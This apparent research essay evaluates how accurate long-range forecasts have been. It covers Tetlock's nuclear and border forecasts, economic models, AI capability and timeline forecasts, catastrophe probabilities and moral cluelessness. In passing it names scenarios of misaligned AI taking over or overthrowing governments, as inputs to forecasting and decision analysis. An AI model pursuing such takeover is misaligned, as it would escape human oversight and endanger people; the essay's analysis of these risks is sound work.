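Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check. Forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer counts. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States at about 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that researchers found for the true number disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Muehlhauser did find forecasts that anyone could check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when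 it reached about 370. But the forecaster gave no probability, so we can't tell how confident they were or how much the miss should count against them.

Calculating a Brier score requires probabilities, and measuring skill requires a simple rival method for comparison. Someone who predicts that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years will be right but will not have shown any skill. Muehlhauser adds that the original forecasters often had little reason to care about accuracy, since even the most prominent exercises he knew of had never checked their results.

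These problems affect the studies of technology forecasts, including Kott and Perconti's assessment of predictions about military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. Muehlhauser liked the methods of a study by Fye and colleagues enough to commission a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but he found the follow-up's results hard to learn from too. Both studies compared forecasters with random guessing, which he did not find a convincing baseline. A hit rate for technology forecasts can't be converted into a discount factor, because nobody knows how often a sensible person without special knowledge would have been right.

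The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his Good Judgment Project, which asked precise questions and collected probabilities. But most of its forecasts covered only the next one to six months. His earlier Expert Political Judgment project asked about periods of up to 25 years, though few of the ten-year outcomes were known when he published the results as a book in 2005. People often cite that book as evidence that expert forecasts decline towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser checked and found the decline smaller than he had assumed. Tetlock himself wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could "predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

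### Twenty-five years of nuclear and border forecasts

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) evaluates forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers counted people who worked on a subject as experts in it, which gave 15 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

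This design fixes most of the question-choice problem, because every forecaster had to answer for the same list of countries at every distance.

| | Events that happened | Brier score from the base rate alone | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
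| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column has the benefit of hindsight, since nobody in 1997 knew how many borders would move, but forecasters still beat it at 10 and 25 years on both subjects. On nuclear weapons, experts' scores averaged 0.034 across all the distances and non-experts' averaged 0.057. At 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

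Experts on borders did no better than anyone else, with 0.097 against 0.092. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the politics of secession, unlike the engineering of a bomb, doesn't follow well-understood principles. The explanation is plausible, but people can come up with one like it for any result after the fact.

Brier error grew by about 0.002 with each added year of forecast distance for nuclear forecasts and 0.005 for border forecasts. These slopes don't measure how fast knowledge decays, because a longer period gives more events time to happen, which makes outcomes more varied and the questions harder for everyone. The error from forecasting only the base rate also grew by about 0.004 a year on both subjects. As distance increased, nuclear forecasters therefore improved relative to the base rate, while border forecasters did slightly worse relative to it.

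Skill separates growth in forecast noise from growth in the spread of possible outcomes. For nuclear experts it was close to zero at 5 years, 0.65 at 10 years and 0.52 at 25. The 5-year figure means little because only one event had happened by then. For borders, skill was about a third at 5 and 10 years and about a seventh at 25. The spread of possible outcomes grew with distance in these forecasts, contrary to Bernard's assumption that it stays the same. On nuclear weapons it grew enough to offset much of the extra noise.

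### How much these scores can bear

Tetlock and colleagues say that the long-range questions were an afterthought in a larger project. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. This rounding hardly changes a Brier score, but it removes the distinction between one in a thousand and one in thirty, which matters a great deal for catastrophes.

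The events are also fewer than they look. The five nuclear outcomes at 25 years come from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appear in both the 1988 and 1997 lists. Three of the nine border changes involve Ethiopia, two involve Russia and two involve Serbia. For nuclear weapons, the significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and distance as independent, so they overstate how certain the experts' lead is.

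The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, so that forecasters had a reasonable chance of success, and left out questions they thought hopeless, such as who would be US president in 25 years. The results therefore show that some 25-year forecasts beat the base rate, but not what share of the questions a policymaker might care about can be forecast that well.

Part of the error in long-range forecasts came from poor reasoning, which people can correct. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. Most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods, and the nuclear experts came closest to the right pattern. Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, most of all at 25 years. A well-run forecasting group should therefore discount its own predictions less than a single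 person's score would suggest.

The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show a more serious problem for anyone interested in catastrophe. Nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But a decade without nuclear use was likely under either forecast, so it tells us very little about which was closer to the truth. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the experts did worse than the other forecasters, with a combined error of 0.85 against 0.73. They recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

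### Economic forecasts over fifty years

Economic records go back far enough to test longer forecasts, if researchers use statistical models instead of human forecasters. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six simple models on ten variables, such as inflation, interest rates and growth in output per person, in up to 18 countries over about 150 years. Using only the data available up to a certain year, starting with 1918, each model predicted a variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Lunsford and West then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. Because the models forecast the same variables at every distance, people's choice of questions cannot distort the comparison.

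Lunsford and West mainly tested whether the models stated their uncertainty correctly, rather than how large the errors were. Each model gave a range that should contain the true value 68% of the time. For variables that tend to return to a normal level, such as growth, one of the best models came close at 10 years. In half of its tests, the range contained the true value between 61% and 80% of the time. At 25 years the figures were 53% and 78%, which they still judge reasonable. At 50 years they found no model that worked well for any type of variable.

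A model can get the range right without predicting the outcome accurately, by giving a very wide range. But epistemic discounting depends on getting the range right, since a forecast's weight depends on its noise. These results suggest that for some economic variables we know the noise out to about 25 years, but that the simple models estimate it wrongly at 50 years. A planner who applies a precise discount for forecast uncertainty to the year 2150 is assuming we know the noise that far ahead, though these models already get it wrong at 50 years.

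The 50-year result is shaky. The earliest forecast covers 1919 to 1968 and the latest covers 1971 to 2020, so there are only two non-overlapping 50-year periods for each country. Both periods include events that hit most of the countries at once, such as a world war in the first and a great inflation in the second. With so few independent trials, even a good model could look badly calibrated.

### Which curves fit

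Estimating a discount factor for a century from now requires extrapolation, and the scores fit very different curves. The table starts from the skill of Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters at 10 and 25 years and extends it in two ways, assuming either that skill falls at a constant yearly rate or that noise grows steadily, as in Bernard's central estimate.

| | Nuclear weapons, experts | Borders, all forecasters |
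|---|---|---|
| Skill at 10 years | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Skill at 25 years | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Skill at 100 years, constant rate | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| Skill at 100 years, steady noise | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Skill at 500 years, constant rate | 0.0004 | practically 0 |
| Skill at 500 years, steady noise | 0.07 | 0.007 |

Both curves pass exactly through the two observed points, so we can't use these scores to determine which is right. At 100 years, the choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of about 1.5 for nuclear weapons and nearly 30 for borders, and the subject matters even more. Under steady noise, the yearly increase in noise is about 3% of the spread of outcomes for nuclear experts and 29% for borders, compared with 1.6% in Bernard's aid trials. Rounding alone could change the border figures a good deal, and one more war in the Caucasus would change them further. But a single yearly rate of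 forecast uncertainty for every subject would be badly wrong for at least one of nuclear weapons and borders.

Tetlock and colleagues drew their own curves, in which errors start at zero and rise towards 1. They project that border forecasters will do no better than saying 50% shortly after 50 years, while nuclear experts will still do better than that after a century. The limit of 1 is odd, because a Brier score of 1 means being always certain and always wrong, and ignorance alone should never make anyone that bad.

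For questions about whether something will have happened by a certain date, error should eventually fall again. If disputed borders keep changing at the rate of the 25 years after 1997, when 9 of 40 did, about 40% will have changed after 50 years, 64% after a century and 95% after three centuries. A forecaster who knows only this rate would have an error score of 0.24 at 50 years, 0.23 at a century and 0.04 at three centuries. Three centuries ahead, we may be unable to say which border will change first, but we can quite safely forecast that a given border will have changed. Error follows the same pattern for Parfit's leaking waste canister. How fast a prediction loses value therefore depends on what it predicts as well as how far ahead the date is.

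Researchers have scored human forecasts out to about 25 years and economic models out to 50, but no scored data reach a century. The 1997 group made longer-range predictions about nuclear war. Experts put the chance of at least one nuclear weapon being used in combat at 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100, and the other forecasters' averages were almost identical, at 30% and 42%. The 50-year question closes in 2047 and the 100-year question in 2097, and each will have a single yes-or-no outcome for all 34 forecasters.

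## How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner than forecasts about borders or nuclear weapons, because researchers keep publishing tests that let anyone compare predicted scores with actual ones. But nearly all the forecasts checked so far are about what AI systems can do rather than the damage they might cause.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI or pandemics, or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They wanted to learn whether people who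 disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about human extinction.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
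|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four measures, superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent evidence, since the same advances in language models drove them all. The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies, so the results do not show a general tendency to underrate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and expected machines to be removing thirty to sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.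 Adjusting all their forecasts to correct for excessive caution would have made these two worse.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two trivial rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

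### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of AI forecasts comes from the research group AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved by only about a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, that date and the date for the automation of all jobs moved earlier by one to five decades.

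The wording of the question mattered even more. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could do every job only by 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be decades later than the first. At a 3% discount rate, an event in 2047 had a weight of 0.49 in 2023, and one in 2116 had a weight of 0.06. The weight a funder used could therefore have differed by a factor of eight depending on which question they took the date from.

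*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about their field. If so, even the optimists expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved the one about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

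Other experts made better forecasts on the same subject but still got the timing wrong. In a 2025 survey, the most confident quarter of respondents put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less. Even 81%, spread evenly over fifteen years, is about a one-in-ten chance each year. Todd, a writer on AI who took part in some of the forecasting panels, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

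### Why early arrivals crowd the record

When every surprise in a record runs in the same direction, selection may be part of the reason. A 2024 prediction that an event would happen in 2054 can be scored by 2026 only if the event came early. If the event is running late, nobody will know until the 2050s. The olympiad question has the same flaw, because AI's gold in 2025 settled it.

Forecasts for a fixed date avoid the problem, since the date arrives whatever happens. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group compared survey answers with scores at the end of 2025:

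| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

These errors are much smaller than thirty years, but they also tend towards underestimation. The FrontierMath forecast was good partly because some people answered after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, which scored 24% when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median among people who answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024, a year before the forecast was due.

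Forecasts for 2026 have done worse. Todd predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of this year, which was higher than most panellists' predictions, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by December, and the two passed $100 billion in July. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. Only the heads of AI companies mostly erred towards optimism. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well by expecting what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

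Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. So the forecasters who underestimated the technology have been roughly right about its economic consequences so far. A catastrophe would also be a consequence of the technology, but it isn't obvious whether forecasts of catastrophe will prove roughly right, like those about the economy, or too low, like those about the technology.

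Most of the errors were about timing. Forecasters generally expected AI to pass these tests eventually, but later than it did. Other errors were about what would happen. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, four as unsettled and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade, and changing the date would not correct it.

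### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast that looked too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. They later clarified that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Preliminary data in July raised that to about 75%, and Todd has since cited 70% to 90%. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

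Meanwhile the forecasters kept moving their dates, first later and then earlier:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that takes over its own development | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
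| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027 (every author) |

The April change shows how forecasters arrive at such a date. One input is the time horizon measured by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. To turn this into a date, a forecaster decides how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace programmers, counts the doublings needed to get there, and multiplies by the doubling time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the required task from three years of work to one year, and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

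A simple version of this calculation starts from the 1.5-hour time horizon that AI had reached in April and counts 2,000 hours to a working year. The old inputs then require twelve doublings, which take 66 months, and the new ones require 10.4 doublings, which take 42 months. (The forecasters' own model gives earlier dates, partly because it allows AI to speed up the research.) The faster doubling time accounts for about eighteen months of the 24-month difference. The other six come from the choice of threshold, which nobody can check until an AI replaces the programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that there may be no finite time horizon at which this happens, and have since added other methods.

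The November change came from evidence outside their model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one, five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, even their model's most aggressive settings had implied a chance below 4% of a speed-up that large by November. Their forecast proved too slow only months after critics could fairly have called the scenario too fast.

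But METR's figure is a judgment, and METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, the same arithmetic gives about 1.2 times, which is much less surprising.

### Mathematics, and the dates people now give

Mathematics accounts for much of the recent change in opinion. In mid-2025 the main news was AI's gold at the mathematical olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) describes how, by December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which djbinder thinks is unprecedented in the history of science. Each success still comes with many failures. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October came from about 4,000 problems, so its model made headway on about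 one in eleven.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes how this changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI is strongest, because a company can test whether a new training recipe works without understanding why.

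The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this, and also accepts that AI's progress has leaned towards work that is easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. He may be conceding too much about counterexamples, which make up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. Most of the results are general proofs. The more serious weakness in his argument is that mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, while testing a training recipe takes scarce computing power.

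In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over whether AI could improve itself enormously with a roughly fixed stock of computers and data. Kokotajlo gives this a better than even chance of happening within about three years. Erdil gives it 10% to 20%, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

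Erdil's dates are late only by the standards of November's debate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the panel gave an 80% chance that AI would match strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at reasonable cost, before 2100. If that does happen before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone with the experts' median views would reach an even chance only after 2050, because they would also see a 20% chance of it not happening this century. The panel expected a time horizon of about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

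The panel's date also needs careful reading, because it is a forecast of when most panellists would agree that such AI exists, not of when it will exist. After outside critics complained about how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported an earlier question of this sort, the institute revised its report, as recorded in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

### Discounting an event whose date is wrong

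Suppose a funder in December 2024 accepted the researchers' median forecast of 2054 and discounted future events at 5% a year. The funder would have given the event a weight of 0.23, because it seemed thirty years away. It was actually 21 months away, so the correct weight was 0.92, four times as high. At 1% a year, the funder's weight would have been only about a quarter too low. Reducing the weight further because thirty-year forecasts are unreliable would have made the error worse, since the forecast date was too late. Uncertainty about a date includes the chance that the event will come sooner, and that chance increases the weight the event should get.

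An early arrival makes only some projects more valuable. Research that takes five years can't help with something that happens in two. A funder who had known the true date would have wanted to fund quicker work or start sooner.

The loss is more limited if AI arrives later than forecast. A funder who spends £1 million in 2026 because AI might automate research in 2027, and then sees it happen in 2040, could have invested the money at 5% and had about £1.9 million to spend in 2039. But much of what the money bought may last. People trained in safety research keep their skills, and a working inspection regime is still useful in 2040. Techniques fitted to the models of 2026 may be worthless by then.

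### Probabilities of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

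| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The scored record bears only on the timing in these estimates. Someone who thought only these two scenarios were possible, and gave the rapid one a 20% chance, would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 60%, because forecasters have so often underestimated the speed of progress, gives 6.8%. Correcting the timing can therefore matter a good deal, but it can't raise the risk above the 10% that these experts estimate under the rapid scenario. The scored forecasts provide no evidence on whether that 10% should be 1% or 50%.

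The rapid-progress figures also imply a yearly hazard of about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% for the rest of the century. This decline is much smaller than a "time of perils" requires. The hazard of extinction would be lower, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity usually leaves survivors.

The tournament's organisers found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their beliefs about long-range risk. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters worry more about extinction, or less, so past accuracy doesn't help settle such disputes. But the result is only limited evidence that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated, because most participants' scores were too similar to distinguish skill from luck, and only some of the questions were about AI.

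Waiting will not help much either. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the odds favoring a forecaster who said 0.08% over one who said 1% will rise by less than 1%. Bolder forecasts are easier to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays the view of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Someone who considers that estimate and a rival one of 1% equally likely to be right should, after a year without such a system, put about 60% on the rival. It would take eight such years to reach 95%. If AI companies do slow down, the forecast no longer applies, and a year without such a system is not evidence for either estimate.

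In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Both groups thought that if such an event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. That implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031, so even this question will probably still be open then.

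## When the direction of a distant effect is unknown

The discounts discussed so far make a distant benefit smaller without turning it into a harm. Applying a hazard rate multiplies the benefit by a number between 0 and 1, and shrinking a noisy estimate towards a prior of zero never changes its sign. But people also disagree about whether some projects help at all. For example, a grant meant to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe might raise that chance instead.

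If we can put a probability on that, expected value handles it easily. Suppose a project will do either B units of good or B units of harm, and the chance of harm is q. Its expected value is

(1 − q)B − qB = (1 − 2q)B

A 45% chance of an equal and opposite effect therefore leaves 10% of the value. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year takes about 2,300 years to reduce the value that far. But a hazard rate can never turn a good project into a bad one, whereas a q of 55% makes the project worth −10% of B. Changing a guess by ten percentage points can therefore turn a project worth funding into one worth stopping. The harm may also be larger than the good. If it is 1.5 times as large, a 45% chance of harm gives an expected value of −12.5% of B.

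A long future does not solve the problem of not knowing whether an effect will be good or bad, because it multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible good. In Tarsney's model, a grant that accidentally lowered humanity's chance of survival would do harm for exactly as long as a successful grant would do good.

The harder case is one where we have no good ground for choosing any value of q. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

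### Lenman's argument

James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are in this position nearly all the time. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, adapts one of his examples, in which a doctor many centuries ago saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Trivial acts have equally distant effects. Driving to work delays other people by a few seconds, which eventually changes the moment at which some couple conceives. A different sperm fertilises the egg, a different person is born, and that person goes on to delay other people.

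MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* present Lenman's argument that if actual consequences determine which act is right, and we can foresee almost none of them, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. We could not tell even whether Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was right, because it changed who was born on an enormous scale. But we know it was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

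Other moral theories need an answer too, since nearly all of them give consequences some weight. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects Moore's view that an act's effects diminish with time. The number of people whose existence depends on the act is likely to grow with each generation, though the effects we could have predicted do fade.

We also can't assume that the unforeseen good and bad effects will balance out, because they almost never do. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each adding or removing one unit of value at random, the net result is typically about 80 units in one direction or the other. If the act also has a foreseeable benefit of one unit, it has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better than not doing it.

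### Effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves answers that the foreseeable unit still decides the matter. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and we have no more reason to believe one story than the other. If we think them equally likely, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless, because we can still tell which act has the higher expected value without knowing how things will turn out.

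Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable when we have no more evidence for one than for another. That rule gives contradictory answers. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", and much smaller if we list every colour. Greaves replies that the contradiction shows only that the rule needs limits. Statisticians rely on something like it whenever they start from a neutral prior, and it clearly applies to the matching stories about the old lady. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves cannot separate the harmless cases from the others and that the problem is worse than she believes.

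Lenman also thought that saving a life is a very weak reason to act when so much else is at stake, a drop in the ocean. Chappell answers that the strength of the reason depends on the size of the drop, and a life is worth no less because larger things are also happening. This seems right to me only as far as the larger effects really do cancel out, so the important cases are those where they might not.

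### Reasons on both sides

Greaves uses the word "complex" only for cases where we have some reason to think that one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is the distribution of bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's deaths that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, perhaps for a long time. Many studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, but some find that births fall by less than the number of lives saved. If the population does grow, that may strain the natural world, or it may bring more inventors and more lives worth living. Foreign charities may also weaken people's demands that their own governments provide health care. Unlike the stories about the old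 lady, these arguments are not mirror images, so we can't assume the two sides are equal.

### A range of probabilities in place of one number

One response is to form a best guess anyway and act on it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves left open whether this is ultimately correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. Mogensen thinks that when evidence is this thin and conflicting, a single precise probability implies more knowledge than we have, and that a reasonable person would instead hold the set of all probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.

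*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) combines this with a decision rule called maximality, under which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Suppose we can say only that a project's chance of doing harm is between 40% and 60%, and that the possible harm and benefit are equally large. Its expected value then ranges from −20% to +20% of B, and the rule ranks it neither above nor below doing nothing.

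Mogensen applies this to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for about $4,500, on GiveWell's 2018 estimate, so $9,000 would save two. But if the future may hold 10^16 lives, as one projection Mogensen cites implies, a rise of 2 × 10^−16 in the chance of extinction would cancel the expected benefit of saving both children. Nobody can rule out that bed nets raise the risk of extinction by that much more than treats do, or that bed nets lower it. So Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets.

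Discounting hardly changes this. With ten billion people living in each century, Stern's 0.1% hazard rate reduces the value of the future to about 100 billion lives, and a pure time preference of 1.5% reduces it to under seven billion. The change in extinction risk that cancels two lives is then 2 × 10^−11 at Stern's rate and 3 × 10^−10 at 1.5%, both far too small to detect.

Unranked options differ from equal ones. Adding a dollar to one of two equal options would make it better than the other, but this usually isn't true of unranked options. The rule also treats cautious projects oddly. Suppose the set contains just two probability functions. A safe project has an expected value of +1 under both, and a gamble has an expected value of +10 under one and −10 under the other. The rule ranks the safe project above doing nothing but not above the gamble.

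There are good reasons to doubt maximality. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another does the opposite. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But maximality lets someone whose probability of rain runs from 30% to 70% refuse each bet in turn, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback, and defends maximality only by arguing that the alternatives have drawbacks too. He also admits that he cannot prove our probabilities must be spread widely enough for his conclusion, and appeals to intuition instead.

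*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that such a range has no sharp edges. Under maximality, the most extreme probability in the range can prevent a verdict, even though we could easily have made the range slightly narrower. If our range for the chance of harm were 40% to 49%, the project would be worth funding, but if it were 40% to 51%, we would have no answer. It would be more natural to give less weight to probabilities that are harder to defend.

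Greaves raises a different doubt by comparing donors' choices with decisions about which job to take, whether to have children or whether a country should go to war. These decisions also involve conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make them without feeling paralysed, and perhaps donors should too.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on altruistic decision-making, argues that considerations we don't know about are a deeper problem than the known ones discussed so far. He calls this problem unawareness. Some outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and we picture others too vaguely to evaluate. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the universe it can reach.

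DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example of a campaign for the welfare of AI systems. Someone points out that sympathy for AI could make it easier for a hostile system to take over. The campaigner should then wonder how many other such considerations remain undiscovered, and whether they favour the campaign. The undiscovered ones may not cancel as the stories about the old lady did, because people do not come across considerations at random. People who like to act may notice reasons for acting, while people who fear blame may notice the risks. If the known considerations add up to +10 and the unknown ones could be worth anything from −30 to +30, the total lies between −20 and +40, so it could be negative or positive. DiGiovanni thinks this is true of nearly every comparison of overall consequences, and concludes that concern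 for everyone's welfare across all time gives us no reason to prefer one project to another.

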